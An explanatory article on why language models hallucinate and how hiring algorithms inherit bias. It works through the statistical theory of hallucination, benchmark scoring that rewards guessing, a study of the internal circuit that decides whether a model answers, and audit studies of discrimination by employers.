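# Hallucination and inherited bias in language models and hiring algorithms

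## What are hallucination and inherited bias?

Hallucination and inherited bias are two kinds of failure in machine-learning systems, and both result from the way these programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or not supported by the material the model was given, such as the wrong birthday for a scholar. Inherited bias is a difference in how a model treats groups of people, learned from past decisions or text. For example, a hiring program may rank women lower because recruiters used to do so.

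### How a résumé screener learns

A résumé screener is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. Its classes are applicants worth interviewing and the rest. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built one from 88,666 applications for professional jobs at a large American company between 2016 and 2019. They represented each application as a row of features, such as degrees, internships, past employers, a referral, race and gender. The label, which the model has to predict, was whether the company would hire the applicant after an interview.

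Their model is a form of logistic regression. It gives every feature a weight. To score an applicant, it starts from a fixed value, adds the weights of the features the applicant has, and turns the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). In an invented example, the starting value is −3.0, an internship has a weight of 0.8, and a referral has a weight of 1.2. An applicant with both has a total of −1.0, which the formula converts to 27 percent. Without the referral, the total is −2.2 and the probability is 10 percent.

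Training sets the weights. Suppose the company did hire the applicant with the 27 percent score. The prediction was 0.73 too low, so a training step one-tenth that size adds 0.073 to the weight of each feature the applicant had. If the company had rejected the applicant, the prediction would have been 0.27 too high, and the step would have subtracted 0.027 from each of those weights. After many passes through the data, the upward and downward corrections cancel, and each weight reflects how strongly its feature was associated with being hired. The calculation does not use the company's reasons for preferring the people it hired.

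The choice of label therefore matters a great deal. A developer can also train a model on recruiters' choices of whom to interview, as Li and colleagues did to simulate the company's recruiters, and such a model copies those choices whether or not they were good. The hiring label has a different weakness, because recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on the résumé alone and nobody knows how those people would have done in an interview. Data that include outcomes only for people an earlier decision-maker selected are said to have selective labels.

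The researchers estimate that 32 percent of the screener's picks would have been hired, compared with 10 percent of the recruiters' picks. The screener would also have cut Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews from 9.4 percent to 4.2 percent, while raising women's share. The drop shows how much a change of screener can affect who gets an interview, but it doesn't prove discrimination, since groups of applicants can differ in other features too.

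### How a language model learns

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and drawing from them. Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error in predicting the next token, and that when the model writes, it adds one token and then predicts again from the longer text. Training follows the screener's procedure on a vast scale, with the next token as the label. After "the capital of France is", the training text nearly always continues with "Paris", so the weights shift until the model gives that continuation a probability close to certain. After "her birthday is", the text continues in hundreds of ways, so the model spreads the probability across many dates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that no sentence in the training text is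 labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. The result is a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. One example is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which published all the data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by shorter runs on selected material. In post-training, the model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally received rewards for good answers of its own. For the larger version, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth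 of the pretraining text. Such a model therefore probably absorbed most of what it knows about people and facts during pretraining.

### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In research on summaries, it came to cover any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Türkoğlu reports that, by roughly this measure, InstructGPT, an early post-trained model, hallucinated in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for the older GPT-3. Chatbots then began answering questions without a source document, and the emphasis moved to whether their answers were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible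 falsehoods.

Some hallucinations contradict the prompt, which is the text the user supplied, and others contradict facts about the world. Kalai and colleagues found both kinds in DeepSeek-V3. When they asked it how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word in the prompt contains only one. They also asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

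An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the text supplied in the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but contradicts the prompt, so it is an error if the user wanted a summary of the document but not if they wanted to know about Google.

Researchers usually call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the prompt and "extrinsic" otherwise, but they disagree on what "extrinsic" covers. In the older usage, an extrinsic statement is one that a reader cannot verify from the source, and it may well be true. Kalai and colleagues use the word for a statement that contradicts the training data or reality. *HalluLens* (2025), a test for hallucination, defines it by the training data alone, so an answer that was correct when the training text was written but is now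 out of date does not count. Such an answer can still mislead the person who relies on it, but the definition separates errors caused by outdated training data from those the model made up.

### Where inherited bias comes from

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) tells a story about two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, trained on ratings that people gave, and it gives women lower scores than men. He also collects more examples of women, but the scores don't improve. The term "biased data" describes both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

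The colleague's problem is biased past decisions. If recruiters advanced 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 equally qualified women, a model that can tell the groups apart will learn rates of 30 and 20 percent. Doubling the data from the same recruiters doesn't help, because 60 of 200 and 40 of 200 are the same rates. Sex is a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, but deleting its column from the data may not help either. Other features, such as attendance at a women's college, can act as proxies that reveal a person's sex without naming it. The best-known example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which penalised résumés for words like "women's".

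The smile detector suffered from under-representation. If recruiters treat everyone alike and advance 30 percent of candidates, but the data contain only ten women, the rate among those ten will typically differ from the true rate by about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 women, the typical difference is about 1.4 points, so more data fixes this problem. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, about 45 percent of them from the United States and 2.1 percent from India. A classifier trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan than in pictures from North America and Western Europe.

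Language models can also inherit bias from how text describes people, even when no one has made a decision about those people. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that reference letters describe women in warmer, more communal terms and men in terms of drive and action, and that job advertisements in male-dominated fields use more masculine wording. A model that predicts text well has to predict these habits too. Gathering more text does not fix this by itself because, as Türkoğlu notes, critics argue that the web and the filters applied to it favour views that are already dominant. Bias can be a concern even when the text is accurate. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect the fact that women led 5 percent of the 500 largest American companies in 2018, a question that more accurate data cannot answer.

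### A gap and a pattern

OpenAI explains hallucination by comparing it to labelling pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given enough labelled pictures. But if the labels are the pets' birthdays, it will keep making errors no matter how good it is, because nothing in a picture indicates the date. Spelling, like telling cats from dogs, can be learned from examples, and large models rarely misspell. A little-known person's birthday is like a pet's, in that when the training text does not settle the date, a model that answers anyway has to make one up.

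Inherited bias is a learnable pattern, like the difference between cats and dogs. If recruiters showed a preference over thousands of decisions, a good model will learn it. Inherited bias therefore reproduces a pattern in the data, whereas hallucination fills a gap in the data. This difference also affects testing. A list of correct birthdays will expose an invented one. But if a screener is tested against more decisions by the same recruiters, a model that predicts a selection rate of 30 percent for men and 20 percent for women will score as accurate, and correcting the disparity would lower its score.

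The distinction between hallucination and inherited bias is imprecise. Some hallucinations occur even when there is a pattern to learn. Counting letters follows a regular rule, for example, and Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to models that fit a pattern badly. Under-representation, meanwhile, is a kind of gap in the data. The two failures are most alike there, because a model with little information about a group falls back on the pattern for everyone else.

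### Measuring discrimination by employers

All this assumes that past hiring contains a discriminatory pattern. Employment statistics alone cannot establish that, because employers see things about applicants that no survey records. Paired-résumé audits avoid this problem. Researchers send employers invented applications of equal quality, randomly assign each a name that signals race or sex, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in replies larger than chance would produce comes from the name. The callback gap is the difference between two groups' callback rates, in percentage points.

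For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They took names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people in a street survey did not readily identify with a race. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and each pair had one white-sounding name and one Black-sounding name.

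Half of the 4,870 résumés had white-sounding names and half had Black-sounding names. Résumés with white names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for Black names, or about one callback for every ten applications versus one for every fifteen. A white name was estimated to be worth about eight extra years of experience. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

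The paper lists several limits. The study measured callbacks, not job offers or wages, some employers may not have noticed the names, and newspaper advertisements are only one way of finding work. The study also covered only two cities and four kinds of job, which is a narrow base.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much broader experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, choosing each company's jobs from different counties and aiming for four pairs of applications per job. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 percent of those with distinctively Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points in a regression that adjusted for the other details of the résumés.

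Keita and colleagues cite this number as 2.1 points, but Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, cite it as 1.6. The original paper supports 2.1, which is the average in both its abstract and its main regression. The paper's 1.6 figure is one estimate of how much the gap varies from company to company.

That variation between companies is large. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, with a false-discovery rate of no more than 5 percent. Men and women fared equally on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gaps were similar across the outside software systems that ran the companies' application pages, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies.

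The fall from 3.2 points to 2.1 is weak evidence of progress over those twenty years, because the later study covered different jobs at much larger employers, and its applicants heard back far more often. A review that Keita and colleagues cite, covering more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time.

Kline and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, the same type of model as the résumé screener, to the employers' responses. The weight on a distinctively Black name was −0.115. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates imply a weight of about −0.44. A developer who trained a screener on those employers' replies, with the names among the features, would get much the same weights without making any mistake in the training.

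## Why does training on text produce false statements?

A language model trained only on true sentences can still write false ones. In pretraining, a base model learns to match the probabilities of text in general. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does this well will make certain kinds of errors, and they estimate how many. A program can avoid false statements by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting true text word for word, but it would match those probabilities badly.

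### From writing to classifying

Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem, in which a classifier decides whether a plausible statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which the proof assumes has no errors, and the other half are picked at random from E. The classifier's error rate on this mixture is err_iiv, which would be 1/2 if it guessed by tossing a coin.

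Any base model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. The model's error rate as a writer, err, is the probability that a statement it produces belongs to E. The two rates are related by

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Together, all the statements above the threshold make up some share of the model's output and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between those two shares.

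One person's birthday is enough to check the formula. Of the 365 possible statements, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all errors. It is right about every error and wrong about the valid date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date's probability exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the true rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73 percent.

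The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement's weight in the test is half of 1/|E|. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the argument depends on δ. When δ is small, statements below the threshold are about as common in the model's output as in the training text. There are only |V| valid statements, and the model writes each one below the threshold with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so few of the below-threshold statements in the output can be valid and the rest must be false.

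The same reasoning applies to a model that answers questions, except that |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each piece of real text, and the average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that the statements above the threshold make up 70 percent of the training text but only 60 percent of the model's output, so that δ is 0.1. Multiplying the model's probabilities for those statements by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they still total 1, lowers the loss. The loss initially falls at a rate of exactly δ for each unit increase in the multiplier. When δ is large, this simple adjustment would therefore improve the model, and training will tend to make it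 if the model is flexible enough.

A small δ is a weak requirement. A model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero and be useless, just as a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but unhelpful. There is some direct evidence that base models meet stricter standards. On a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities that the base version of GPT-4 gave to its answers closely matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning.

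The evidence is less favourable for long passages. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the randomness of models' writing with their loss on human text. Earlier work had found that models' writing becomes more random, and worse, as it gets longer. Cao found that larger models accumulated this error at about the same rate as smaller ones, across a range from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites this result as evidence against the hope that calibration will improve as models become more capable.

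Cao's finding shows that a low loss does not guarantee every kind of calibration. It does not refute the assumption, because Cao's measure differs from δ, which concerns a single threshold. Developers usually deal with the problem by excluding the least likely tokens when the model generates text. This truncation produces a different distribution with its own δ, and the argument from the loss does not show that this δ is small.

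### Facts that appear only once

The formula is informative only if we know something about err_iiv, which is close to zero for spelling. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already worked out the case of arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday. They contrast these with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right without having seen.

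For arbitrary facts, the risk of false statements depends on how often questions concern something absent from the training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this "missing mass" from the data alone. The estimate, called the singleton rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of examples. In a hypothetical set of ten sentences about birthdays, five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give those of two people who appear nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 2/10. This is a sensible estimate because, if each sentence is removed in turn, the other nine lack that birthday in two cases out of ten, which suggests that about 20 percent of future mentions should concern someone new.

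The singletons are only a gauge. A model may have memorised every one of them, and the errors that the proof counts are about people whose birthdays it has never seen. For those people, the dates might as well be drawn at random after training has finished, because nothing in the data depends on them. A classifier fixed beforehand will on average be wrong half the time. Doubling that gives 1, so 2·err_iiv is at least about as large as the missing mass, and the singleton rate can stand in for it. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

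err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 stands for the two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for chance variation in which examples the training data include.

Suppose there are 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20 percent and 364 wrong dates for each person. Then the term 2/364 is 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the sampling term is 145.5 divided by 10,000, or 1.5 points. Subtracting both from the singleton rate gives a minimum error rate of about 18 percent, less δ. With 10,000 examples, the sampling term alone is 90 points, so the bound is negative and the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate, though the model might make just as many errors.

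| Training examples | Sampling term (percentage points) | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training text, abstains at the rate found there, and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1 percent.

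Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that cleaner training text with more "I don't know" answers would not remove most hallucinations. That model learns how often people abstain on a question, which has no connection with whether the answer was in its own training data.

The theory also separates facts that a base model should get wrong from those it should not. Models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala apply the same reasoning to references. Authors and indexes list even an uncited article in several places, so few references are singletons, and there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The singleton bound therefore does not explain invented references, which were among the most notorious hallucinations and led a court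 to fine lawyers $5,000 over fictitious cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one explanation, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

Some information can appear only once even in a large part of the web. Kalai and Vempala argue that in many collections that follow a power law, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates deliberately, and plenty of public text, such as meeting minutes, records things that nobody repeats.

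### Experiments on the singleton rate

The main experimental test is in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025). Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100 percent by changing how often records repeated, and the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. This is half the rise that the singleton rate alone would suggest. The bound allows for this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

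They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. They also tested the other half of the theory, that a miscalibrated model can hallucinate at a rate below the bound. Near the end of training, they repeated 5 percent of the biographies ten times each, which made the smallest model overconfident about those people. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 percent, and its accuracy when prompted for a particular fact held steady. The GPT-2 models improved by only 8 to 10 percent when the repetition came at the start of training, and got worse when it came at the end.

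These results are better evidence for the direction of the predicted effect than for its size. Miao and Kearns say the exact relationship varied a good deal between models and datasets, so they treated the formula as a guide. The models were tiny by current standards, and they learned the biographies in fine-tuning, not pretraining. The paper's listed reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who made the prediction. An independent test that counts singletons in a modern model's full pretraining data would be stronger evidence.

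### Errors that have another cause

Some facts follow a rule that the model cannot represent. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Whether the sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. The probability of "her mind" is therefore the same for both sentences, as is the probability of "his mind", so the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

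DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and correctly counts one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, then the data were sufficient and the error came from the weaker model.

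Other tasks are too hard for any efficient program. If a cipher is secure, a model without the key cannot distinguish the correct decryption of a message from a wrong one, so a calibrated model that gives a decryption will nearly always be wrong.

Unfamiliar prompts cause errors too. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may wrongly answer "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because the question may be rare in the training text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, and almost none of the training text contains a retraction at such a point.

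Finally, models copy falsehoods from the training text. The proof assumes error-free text, so copied errors add to those it predicts. Repetition makes a model less likely to get an arbitrary fact wrong, but it also teaches the model a falsehood more thoroughly. If 30 of every 100 sentences on some topic state a myth, a well-calibrated base model will state it about 30 percent of the time.

An error copied from the training text is a pattern in the data, like the recruiters' preferences that a screener learns, so more text from the same sources will not remove it. Some definitions of hallucination look only at the training data, and a copied error would not be a hallucination under them. Kalai and colleagues report that post-training does reduce some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

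### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a program with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, which never makes a false statement because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. When OpenAI published the theory, heise online's *OpenAI Paper* nevertheless reported that hallucinations were "apparently unavoidable".

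The program is consistent with the bound because it is badly calibrated. In the extreme case, a program always abstains on questions that the training text always answers. Its only output is "I don't know", which never appears as an answer in the text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on its errors disappears. Post-training can move a model some way in this direction, although most tests reward guessing because they give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned against concluding from their result that hallucination is inevitable, although their title suggests that it is.

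Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used the theory of computation to make a separate argument that hallucination is inevitable, because no language model can match every computable function that might define the correct answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if this is right, developers cannot eliminate hallucinations and should aim to manage and disclose them.

The disagreement is largely about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, including an abstention, so their theorem shows that no model can answer everything correctly, not that a model has to state falsehoods. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes hallucination to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. But Xu and colleagues' theorem covers all computable functions, so it cannot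 single out one design, and the proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on the transformer either.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* raises the more practical objection that abstention can suppress a wrong answer, but a model with a mistaken internal picture of the world still cannot do the task. The database program has an extreme form of this weakness, since it is never wrong but can answer very few questions.

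### What an error-free model gives up

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model's output is a statement absent from its training data. If all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that in almost all cases a model that innovates also hallucinates. Their framework treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, and true statements are rare, so any new statement is almost certainly false. A model can therefore avoid hallucination only by never going beyond its training data, and more data does not help if the model still innovates at the same rate.

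That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about unseen statements. A model that has learned arithmetic can write a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data. The framework does not account for such knowledge, and abstaining does not help a model in the framework either, unless "I don't know" is among the statements in the data. Das and Srivastava found that innovation and error rose together when simple models generated customer reviews. However, the judges only assessed whether each output could pass as a review, so the experiment did not test factual accuracy.

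*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption and treats some unseen statements as plausible candidates. A model that proposes these candidates will produce both discoveries and falsehoods. If each candidate has a 50 percent chance of being true, the model will produce an average of one falsehood per discovery. If the chance is 10 percent, it will produce an average of nine.

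Researchers trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. The test answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct discoveries, and the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. A developer who removes singletons to reduce hallucination may therefore also lose correct new answers.

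Mathematicians have studied a related trade-off in a setting called generation in the limit. An opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must produce a string from the language that the opponent has not yet shown. Kalai and colleagues cite results showing that, for many collections, an algorithm that goes beyond its examples must either make errors or lack full breadth, meaning that it never produces part of the language.

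In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allowed the algorithm to keep making errors forever, at a limited rate. For any error rate above zero, they constructed a collection of languages that an algorithm can handle at that rate but at no lower one. In some of their collections, breadth has a limit that allowing more errors cannot raise. These collections all have to be uncountable, meaning too large to put in a numbered list. For any collection that can be listed, an algorithm can stop making errors after a finite time and still cover half of the language, which is the most that any algorithm can guarantee. The results therefore show what is possible in principle, and do not predict the error rate of any actual language model.

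## Why do models still guess, and how often?

Post-training can teach a model to abstain where a base model would make up an answer, but many of the errors that pretraining causes still reach users. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to the tests that developers use to compare models, most of which reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, and a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 5 percent chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 50 points and give about 950 false answers, while a model that always abstains will score zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance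 of being right.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right 20.6 percent of the time and wrong 76.8 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini was right 16.0 percent of the time, wrong 20.8 percent of the time, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained, not because it knew less. When the researchers added an instruction to guess if unsure, it answered almost everything and moved slightly ahead, by 21.8 to 20.2 percent.

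Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine, including tests of science, mathematics and software repair, gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user, which could include "I don't know", but 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

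Developers use these scores to choose training data, designs and methods, so the scoring can affect a model even if nobody trains it on the test. Kalai and colleagues infer this effect from developers' incentives. They did not train models under different scoring rules and compare how often they hallucinated.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to make errors cost something. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

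p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

When p equals t, the expected score is t − t = 0, so the model gains nothing by answering. The expected score is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below t.

When t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 60 percent confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If it is 80 percent confident, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary scoring, the expected scores would be 0.6 and 0.8 points, and the model should answer in both cases. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the 3-point penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at 67 percent.) A test can create the same incentive by awarding 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error.

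India's engineering entrance exam has penalised wrong answers, as did the American SAT in earlier years. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests for language models state the penalty in each question, a format they call an "open rubric", and that established benchmarks adopt it. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the question states the penalty, evaluators can check whether a model abstains more often as the penalty rises.

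To see how scoring affects whether a fix looks worthwhile, they tested a simple one on four leading models in February 2026. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Each cell in the table shows the model's score without this check, then its score with it.

| Model | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
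| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but would adopt it for all four after adding a penalty for errors. The questions behind these scores did not mention the penalty, so the change in scoring alone reverses the decision. Separately, telling the models about the penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check.

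The paper also reports that a different check, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains, improves accuracy when the question states that errors carry no penalty. The change of check makes this result less impressive.

The models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 stated in the question, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model has to estimate how much an error would matter.

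### How a network decides whether to answer

A model can apply a threshold only if something in its network tracks whether it is likely to be right. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies that found such signals. Researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from a network's internal activity whether a question was answerable, and altered that activity to change how often the model abstained. Other studies found mechanisms that recognise familiar names, and traced some hallucinations to those mechanisms misfiring. These studies did not explain why a model would still answer confidently when the signal against answering was present.

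In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported a search for the parts of the network that make this decision. They studied ten post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took 1,000 test questions from each of three collections. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

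Before a model writes its first token, it scores every possible token. The researchers took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". If the scores are 14 and 12.5, the margin is +1.5 and the model should answer. If the margin is negative, it should abstain. The sign of the margin matched what the models wrote in 97.6 percent of cases. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the networks contained relevant information, but 27 percent of unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more.

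The model computes these scores from the sum of many components' outputs. Some components are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and others are multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each position. Nguyen and colleagues gave each component a gate that could turn its output down or off. They first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued the training in two ways, once pushing all the gates to open and once pushing them all to close.

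Most gates gave way to the pressure. Those that stayed open despite pressure to close identified components that promote answering, and those that stayed closed despite pressure to open identified components that promote abstention. The paper calls these components the commit-abstain circuit. They made up 2.0 to 11.8 percent of the components the researchers tested, with a median of 5.2 percent. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. By the later layers, the margin was often already too high for the abstention components to reverse.

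The researchers then amplified the answering components up to threefold. This cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0 to 21.0 percent of answerable questions, but raised wrongful answers from 29.6 to 41.8 percent of unanswerable ones. Amplifying the abstention components instead lowered wrongful answers to 19.7 percent and raised wrongful abstentions to 41.5 percent. Amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstention components even 1,000-fold did not eliminate wrongful answers.

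Removing the abstention components made models switch from abstaining to answering more often than the other way, as expected. But removing the answering components also led mostly to more answers. The margin became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so these components evidently do more than push the model towards an answer.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the circuit and decide when to abstain. It decided correctly 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for the model's own margin. The same kind of network did no better than the margin when it read random components from outside the circuit, so the choice of components matters. But an earlier detector called HaMI, which reads the model's activity without first locating a circuit, averages 79.2 percent across the same models. Locating the circuit is therefore more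 useful for explaining the decision than for improving it.

The study covers only unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether the same circuit governs questions that have an answer the model has not learned, such as a little-known scholar's birthday. They reproduced the improvement in two models, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, but the largest commercial models remain untested. They also did not examine whether right-or-wrong scoring produced the imbalance between the two groups of components.

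### How often current models answer wrongly

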